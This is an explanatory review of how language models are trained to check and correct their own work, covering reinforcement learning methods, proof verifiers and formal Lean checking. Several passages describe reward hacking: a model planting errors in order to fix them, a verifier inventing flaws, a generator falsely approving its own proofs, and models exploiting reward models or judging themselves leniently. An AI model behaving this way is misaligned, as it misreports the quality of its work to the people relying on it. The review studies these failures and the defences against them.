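In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. This addresses distribution shift, because the model practices on its own current errors, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems without learning to revise, by writing its best answer first and then repeating it.

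SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't improve its score by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

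r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 2. Adding the reward for the first answer, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers (3 against 2), so the bonus could in principle teach a model to start with a mistake that it can then fix. There is no sign of this in the results, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revising.

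In one example, the trained model must find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It first calculates 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the wrong remainder, 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, and gets the right answer, 3.

The paper's headline result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. Revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4. Across the 500 problems, SCoRe corrected six more wrong answers than the untrained model did and changed 72 fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving correct answers alone, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to correct. The untrained model's large loss was also partly due to the prompt, since it lost only one point with prompts in the style of Self-Refine. On HumanEval, revision raised SCoRe's accuracy from 52.4%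 to 64.6%, and the gain came mostly from fixing incorrect programs. SCoRe fixed about 12 more programs than the untrained model did and broke three fewer.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a model to answer only once, and it was right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's revised answers beat that by 2.6 points but take two attempts. Majority voting allows a fairer comparison, because both methods can generate 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions after the model had revised each one raised it by 10.5. This is better evidence that the model had learned something useful than the headline result is. The researchers trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

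### Re-checking that nobody taught

SCoRe needs a prompt to start the revision, but reasoning models revise without one, partway through a single long answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described how this behavior can emerge. DeepSeek-AI trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a program could grade. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average and discouraged the rest. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format, so the model was never directly rewarded for checking its work.

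During training, the model, R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer answers. It began to re-examine its steps and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. In a well-known example, an intermediate version tries to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, reaches an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. Over the full training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

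The re-checking may have caused that rise, or the two may only have grown together. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and used another model to mark every place where a solution reached a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as re-checking.

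More than 90% of the models' re-checks ended with the same answer or another right one, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Re-checking took up 17% to 48% of the models' text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Re-checking is more useful than these figures suggest. A model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer, and a gain of a few points can be a decent share of the errors that remain. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at what a detector flagged as its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so re-checking may have removed up to a fifth of its errors. All eight models gained accuracy after their first answers, whereas most of the models tested in 2023 lost accuracy when they reviewed theirs.

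Even so, better first answers account for most of the improvement from training. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of re-checking grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from long solutions full of re-checks, so this doesn't show how much re-checking a base model would learn to do from the same training. The method also credits any correction a model makes before its first complete answer to that answer, not to re-checking. It would probably treat R1-Zero's backtracking from its polynomial the same way.

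Imitation was again a poor way to teach correction. The researchers trained two small models on example solutions and varied the share in which re-checking had fixed a wrong answer, from none to all. The models became no better at fixing their own wrong answers.

Re-checks may confirm answers so often partly because of how models check. *S2R* (2025) reports that existing models, when prompted to verify a solution, tend to solve the problem again and compare the answers, which can repeat the original misunderstanding.

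### Recovering from planted errors

If reinforcement learning on final answers alone can produce re-checking, models probably had some of that ability before the training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for it directly in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, planted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The original model then continued the solution as if it had written the error itself. In a second version, all the models continued the same set of openings, written by another model.

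| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in its own opening | GSM8K, error in another model's opening | MATH, no error | MATH, error in its own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
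| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

R1 recovered almost completely. The two large models without reasoning training recovered from a substantial share of the errors without being prompted to look for any. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changes this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculates with 1.5, then notes that the problem gives 1.2 and restarts the calculation. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies a trait that strong models already have.

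The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. The large models still failed on more than half of the GSM8K problems after a simple error, and the small ones failed on nearly all of them. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. A model can spot a number that contradicts the problem statement by rereading the statement, but its own errors often come from misreading it. QwQ recovered much less often when the opening was in another model's style, which suggests that its checking depended on continuing the kind of text it usually writes.

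### Correcting the user but not itself

A model may fail to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's partial reply, as if the model had written it. When the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explains that the answer is 2, but when the same sentence appears as the model's own, it ends its reply without correcting the error.

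Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be someone else's. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps that language models had actually made when solving mathematics problems.

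Tsui's result contradicts Silver and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, recovered to 45% of its normal GSM8K accuracy in Silver's. On Tsui's altered GSM8K solutions it had a blind spot of 69%, meaning its accuracy with its own errors was 31% of its accuracy with the user's errors. The figures look further apart than they are because Silver reports the share of accuracy the model kept, while Tsui reports the share it lost. The position of the error may explain some of the remaining difference, because Silver's models still had a solution to finish, while a model that has apparently just given its answer can stop.

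Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% with its reasoning mode off, 86.8% with the mode off and "Wait" added, and 84.3% with the mode on. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix these errors. However, every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" might lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the FlipFlop experiment, challenges such as "Are you sure?" often had that effect.

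Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction data favors polished answers, and its typical response contains no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two large sets of solutions written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 solutions of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

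The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how many natural errors a model could fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they were able to catch, but it suggests that prompting a model to recheck its work will leave most of its natural errors uncorrected.

### Training one model to solve and to check

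If checking is a separate skill, developers can reward it separately. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this within a single training run. The model earns a reward for each problem it solves correctly. Its recent solutions go into a buffer, and it also earns a reward when it judges one of them and its verdict agrees with the answer key. The buffer drops old solutions so that the model practices checking for the kinds of mistakes it currently makes.

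A flat reward for correct verdicts worked badly. As the model improved, most of its solutions were right, so it could do well by accepting everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled the reward by how surprising the verdict is. If a share c of the solutions to a problem is right, then

reward for accepting a right solution = 2(1 − c)

reward for rejecting a wrong solution = 2c

If seven of eight solutions are right, accepting a right one earns 0.25 and rejecting the wrong one earns 1.75. A model that accepts everything then earns the same on average as one that rejects everything, and it can do better only by telling right solutions from wrong ones.

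| Model | Test | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to solve and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 62.0% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 80.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 24.3% | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Adding verification did not hurt problem solving and may have helped it a little. The verdicts are less impressive next to a baseline that accepts or rejects every solution. The 7B model judged 87.2% of its own MATH solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the base model and 85.2% for GPT-4o. But 83.6% of the 7B model's solutions were right, so accepting them all would have scored nearly as well. On the AIME, the 1.5B model judged 56.7% of its solutions correctly, about what it would have scored by rejecting them all.

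The verdicts can help to choose an answer. With 16 samples per problem, weighting each vote by the 7B model's confidence that the solution was right beat a plain majority vote on four of five tests, by 0.6 to 3 points, and lost by 2.7 points on the fifth. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained models in a similar way. They found gains over voting with four samples of 0.2 points for a 3B model and 1.9 points for a 7B one.

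In their experiments, training a 1.5B model only to solve problems did not teach it to judge its own solutions. It predicted the correct score for them 26.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible scores. The same model trained with their method predicted the correct score 74.5% of the time.

### Which skill carries over to the other

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether learning to solve problems improves verification, and whether learning to verify improves problem solving. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. One copy of each model earned rewards only for correct answers. The other also wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for judging them correctly. Half of the solutions it judged were right and half wrong, so it could not do well by giving every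 solution the same verdict.

In the table, solving accuracy and solution length are averages over six tests. The verdicts are on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| 1.5B | Verify | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% | 45.6% |
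| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| 3B | Verify | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| 7B | Verify | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% | 64.5% |

Models rewarded only for judging solutions solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for solving them. The 7B model trained to judge also wrote about a quarter as much text as the 7B model trained to solve. Training to solve problems didn't change how well the 1.5B model judged solutions, and it made the 3B model worse at judging them.

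The 7B model doesn't fit this pattern. Learning to solve improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as learning to verify did (5.0). Although these verdicts were on another model's work, the result is a reason to doubt that the asymmetry holds for large models, which the researchers did not test. Matching solve training is also a modest result at the smallest size, because that training raised the 1.5B model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

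The researchers think that a model trained to verify notices sooner when its solution is going wrong. As evidence, they report a test in which GPT-4.1 planted errors in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to verify recovered far more often than the one trained to solve, which did little better than the untrained model. Part of the explanation may be simpler. If models verify by solving the problem again, as *S2R* reports, then rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards correct solutions.

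Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised average accuracy over solve-only training by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the smallest, middle and largest models. Mixing both rewards into every step did worse, and it left the 7B model less accurate than solve-only training did.

### Where the known answers went in

All of these models work without an outside checker when someone uses them. SCoRe has no answer key for checking its first answer, and R1 has no external program to flag mistakes in its reasoning. This intrinsic self-correction improves accuracy.

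These models received a lot of outside information earlier, during training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, and a program marked each answer right or wrong, giving about 5.3 million verdicts. SCoRe used known answers for mathematics and test cases for code. Kumar and colleagues describe its training data as entirely self-generated, but this is true only of the text, since the rewards depended on those answers and test cases. The joint-training methods used each answer key to grade both the model's solutions and its verdicts on them.

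These results therefore don't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding for models without such training. They also don't show that a model can improve its judgment without outside feedback, since a program that had the correct answer corrected that judgment throughout training.

### Tasks without an answer key

The practical value of this training depends on whether the skill carries over to work that no program can grade. There is good evidence that it carries over between similar tasks. A model trained with SCoRe on one set of short Python problems also improved on another. Tsui found transfer between less similar tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot shrank on mathematics problems, even though more than 98% of the solutions used to train it came from outside mathematics.

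In Tsui's experiment, the habit of rechecking answers transferred, but rechecking helps only if the model can judge those answers correctly. That ability may be tied more closely to the training material, as Yax and colleagues found when they trained small models to predict their own accuracy. A model that rechecks its answers in a new field but judges them poorly could change right answers to wrong ones, as the models of 2023 did.

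DeepSeek's results suggest that the benefits are smaller outside mathematics. During a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, the final R1 model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of general helpfulness, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The helpfulness tests measure the overall quality of answers rather than self-correction, so they are only indirect evidence. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares models' pass rates on an open-ended task before and after they reflected on their first attempt, and it reports systematic failures. The three joint-training studies give results only for mathematics.

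Extending this training to tasks such as writing requires a different source of reward. For writing and general questions, DeepSeek used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training taught the model to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the lack of reliable rewards for tasks like writing as an open problem for the whole approach. Using the model's own verdicts as the reward would remove the need for a separate judge, but *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that a model trained this way can raise its measured reward by judging its answers more leniently.

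## Proofs checked by a language model

A grader can compare a number with an answer key or run a program against tests, but checking a written proof requires reading it. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, and one false step can invalidate an argument that otherwise reads well. Few people can check research mathematics and their time is limited, so a model that could reliably check its own proofs would be especially useful.

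### One model as solver, critic and reviser

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a self-checking loop for proofs out of prompts alone. They tried it on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. One general-purpose model does every job, without tools or web access:

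1. It writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigor, and for partial results instead of a guess if the model can't finish.
2. It reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a new prompt, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It must not fix anything. It labels each problem a critical error (a false statement or an invalid inference) or a justification gap (a step that may be true but lacks support).
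4. Optionally, it reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution using the report and goes back to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

Step 4 guards against the failure in the puzzle experiments, where GPT-4 invented criticisms of right answers and the answers were sent back for repair. Checking five times guards against random oversights but, as with numerical answers, does little about a consistent error. If a flawed step is plausible enough that the model misses the flaw 95% of the time, the proof passes all five checks 77% of the time.

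The pipeline solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% in a test by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new contests. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose one for human graders.

The models in MathArena's test were already judging their own work when they chose a solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of self-verification. The pipeline adds both revision and a lot more reasoning. Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft. That limit is too low for a typical IMO problem, so step 2 may help simply by letting it continue. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure when necessary, and the two methods may not have used similar amounts of computation. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints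 for two of the problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

A second test is more convincing because outsiders ran it. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

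Neither test measures the verifier's own accuracy. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that it rarely misses critical errors but may report some gaps that a mathematician would not.

### Training a verifier on expert scores

DeepSeek tried to train models to check proofs instead of prompting them to do it. Reasoning models are usually trained by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

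The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

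The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score. It never sees a reference solution. In reinforcement learning, it earned

score reward = 1 − |its score − the experts' score|

so a verdict of 0.5 on a proof that the experts scored 0 earned half the reward.

Under this reward, the verifier can get full credit on a bad proof by giving it a low score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The score would still be right, but the generator uses the list of flaws to revise its proof, so an invented flaw could lead it to rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

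### Checking the criticism

The remedy is meta-verification, in which a model checks whether the flaws reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to match those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score with an invented reason received little or no reward.

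The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get higher ratings from it. Some of the rise could reflect analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate. Expert grades on the new analyses would have shown whether they were more accurate.

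Meta-verification relies on the fact that a reported error is easier to confirm than to find. To find an error in a long proof, a reader has to examine every step, but to confirm a reported one, they can go straight to the step in question. Shao and colleagues report that models also learn meta-verification from fewer examples. However, meta-verification catches only false alarms, not flaws the verifier overlooks, because it checks only the errors the verifier reports.

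### The generator that approved its own proofs

The researchers next trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out flaws. But when they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

This observation matters for self-verification because the generator started each round of training from the verifier's own weights. It had probably kept much of the verifier's ability to find the flaws but did not use it on a proof it had just written. Tsui's experiments on simpler errors found a similar pattern, with models correcting a mistake in the user's message but not in their own reply. A loop that relied on this generator's assessment of its own proofs would have stopped too early and returned bad ones.

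Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for assessing itself accurately:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high if the generator's own score agrees with the verifier's and its analysis passes meta-verification. The whole reward is zero if the response breaks the required format. The table shows the generator's maximum reward in different cases.

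| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator is rewarded more for admitting that its proof failed than for falsely claiming success, but it is rewarded more still for a better proof. It therefore does best if it finds and fixes as many flaws as it can before it finishes.

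The reward measures honesty only by agreement with the verifier. If the generator and the verifier share a misunderstanding, the generator can earn the full reward for an incorrect proof and for claiming that the proof is correct.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Expert grading was slow. The researchers first used the verifier's analyses to help the experts, then automated the grading:

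1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the majority decides whether the report is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported flaw holds up, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

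In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

Repeated analysis can produce a reliable label even when the verifier catches a flaw only one time in ten. With 30 analyses, the chance that at least one catches it is 96%. Training on that label can then teach the verifier to catch the flaw at the first attempt, without new expert labels. But if the verifier never catches a flaw, the procedure labels the proof as perfect, and training teaches the verifier to accept similar proofs.

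The verifier and the meta-verifier both learned from expert scores before the experts stopped grading, so the last two rounds are not evidence that a model could have learned to judge proofs with no outside checker.

### Sixty-four proofs with sixty-four checks each

For the hardest problems, the final generator both wrote and checked the proofs, without the separate verifier. It started with 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, for 4,096 analyses before any revision. In each round, the program selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws. The model then wrote a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair, up to 512 per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

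Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, is marked out of 120. The model scored 118, and the best human score that year was 90. (The Putnam and Chinese problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen solutions to some of them.)

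These results are the paper's best evidence that the model could judge its own proofs, because here people gave the final verdict. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model typically identified real flaws in its own work. With only four such problems, though, it had few opportunities to approve a bad proof.

The search also makes it practical to require that a proof pass all 64 checks. If the model wrongly reports an error in 5% of its checks of a correct proof, that proof will pass all 64 less than 4% of the time, but if the search produces 100 such proofs, at least one will pass 98% of the time. Like the five checks in Huang and Yang's pipeline, this requirement gives little protection against a flaw that the model almost never detects.

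DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 contest-style problems, and the hardest remained difficult for it. Two other tests in the paper are less independent because DeepSeek's verifier did the grading, and the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier. In the first, which used 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. In the second, which used 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, proofs improved as the model revised them up to seven times.

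### Aletheia and the value of a fresh prompt

Contest problems are short and known to have solutions. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried self-verification on research problems with Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind. Its generator, verifier and reviser all call a Gemini model and work in ordinary mathematical prose. They continue until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit. The agent can also search the web.

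Its designers had noticed the same problem as DeepSeek. Their model missed flaws while writing a solution but could detect them when given the finished solution under a separate prompt, without the reasoning that had led to it. They suggest that training may reward the model for bluffing when it has no answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its conclusion. *QED* (2026), another system for research proofs, separates its prover from its verifier because the two tend to reason in circles when they share a context.

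On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% and beat Deep Think, DeepMind's reasoning system, even when Deep Think used the same base model and more computation. This is a fairer comparison than Huang and Yang's, though Aletheia differs from Deep Think in more than its separate verifier. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and averaged 96% on those. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those answers right. Human experts graded both sets.

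The agent is useful partly because it can return nothing. A mathematician with time to read three proofs would prefer three that are probably right to ten that probably aren't.

### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on a much harder set. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 700 were then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the solutions that its verifier passed:

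| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 |
| Returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Only 31.5% of the graded solutions validly proved anything relevant, and only 13 (6.5%) answered the question that Erdős meant to ask. After its first paper, the team counted five of these 13 as new solutions or partial solutions, and later reduced the count to four after finding that one result was already in the literature.

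The drop from 96% on olympiad problems could occur without any decline in the verifier's judgment, if a smaller share of the solutions to open problems were right to begin with. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. By the filtering formula from the first section, if 80% of the solutions are right, 95% of those it accepts will be right. If only 9% are right, 31% of those it accepts will be.

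Aletheia keeps revising until its verifier approves a proof, so on a problem it can't solve, each attempt is another chance for a flawed proof to pass. If the verifier passes 3% of flawed proofs and the generator submits ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%, assuming the verifier's errors are independent. A person who sees only the approved proof can't tell how many rejected attempts came before it.

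Many of the flaws involved sources. The model invented papers when it had no web access. After it was given access and trained to use it, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes misreported what they proved. For example, it attributed a result about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. A verifier that checks only whether the conclusion follows from the cited theorem will pass such a proof.

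The December figures no longer reflect what AI can solve. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of Erdős problems, notes that the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 included solutions to many of them.

### When experts disagree

Two months after the Erdős experiment, Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent with different base models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four.

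The headline result, that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, counts a problem as solved if either version solved it, and the team used its own expertise to choose between the two solutions. Each version's separate results are a better test of the verifier. According to most of the experts, one version got four of its six solutions right and the other got five of six, so nine of the 12 approved solutions were right.

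The three solutions failed for different reasons. One used an outdated meaning of a technical term and so answered a different question. Another left out too much. The third relied on the claim that spaces with a certain kind of symmetry must have an even Euler characteristic. This doesn't follow without a further assumption, and the problem's official commentary identifies it as a fallacy. The third solution had gone through an additional check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think acted as a strict journal referee. Deep Think classified the solution as fixable and revised it, but the fallacy remained.

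Nine out of 12 is much better than the 31.5% on the Erdős problems. The base models were stronger, and the team had improved the agent. The problems were also more suitable, since every FirstProof question had a known proof, whereas an open conjecture may be false or far too hard to prove.

Even the figure of nine is uncertain. Seven experts read one version's solution to the eighth problem, and five judged it correct. The experts disagreed about whether a sketchy step needed more detail before publication, but none found an error. A verifier trained on human scores inherits this uncertainty, because readers differ on when a concise step becomes a gap.

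*QED* reports a cleaner result. Its prover, using GPT-5.5, wrote 214 candidate proofs for research problems. The verifier accepted only 17, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. Because so few were accepted, the true share of bad proofs among accepted ones could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were good. But it is evidence that a model can check proofs much more strictly than Aletheia's verifier did in December.

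### What a formal checker settles

Formal proofs avoid disputes over how much detail is enough. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Barring a bug in the kernel, Lean is a sound verifier, so any proof it accepts is valid, however the prover found it. A model can't get an invalid step accepted by making it look plausible.

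Unlike the checkers in the puzzle experiments, Lean can reject a correct proof. It requires far more detail than a mathematician would write, so a correct proof in English fails until someone translates it completely into Lean. If a translation fails, the proof may be wrong, or the translator may only have left something out.

Until recently, most research did not use formal proof because translating proofs into a formal language took too much work. Feng and colleagues gave this as one reason to use a natural-language verifier on the Erdős problems, since Lean's libraries covered only a tiny part of the research literature. Models have now made translation much easier. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), for example, Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Claude Code translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean.

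The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

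Quanta Magazine reports that the formal check of the proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, held back one of their results because its Lean check had not finished.

The agents arrived at a correct proof before the formalization began, so their informal methods must have been good enough to get a very long argument right. But OpenAI doesn't report how many false proofs the agents accepted along the way, or how often they checked parts of the argument by running code, so the success doesn't show how reliable informal checking is at this scale.

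A successful Lean proof doesn't show that the original English proof is correct, because a model may fill a gap during translation without flagging it. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for giving students feedback on their proofs by translating them into Lean, which had to guard against such repairs. If the system silently repaired a student's faulty argument, the student would learn that the theorem is true but not that their proof was wrong.

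### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended question. This became a problem in January 2026 with a public repository of formal versions of the Millennium Prize Problems. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Tomas Skrivan and Mirek Olšák found that the repository's version of the Navier–Stokes problem was faulty.

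The repository split the problem into two claims, one that smooth solutions exist for all time and one that they break down. The first claim required a solution to last for an infinite time, but the definition of a solution allowed only a finite duration, so no solution could satisfy it. Olšák disproved the claim in a few lines. The second claim failed because a prover was free to choose the region containing the fluid. In an empty region, every equation holds trivially, so a "solution" always outlasts any supposed breakdown. Lean's rules therefore allowed a proof that smooth solutions neither exist for all time nor break down, which was valid but unrelated to the behavior of fluids.

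Skrivan worried that an AI system could find such a trick and bury it in a long, impressive-looking proof. Jason Rute, another participant, expected people to catch it quickly in a proof of a famous problem, because so many would examine the files. He was more concerned about minor theorems that nobody would look at closely.

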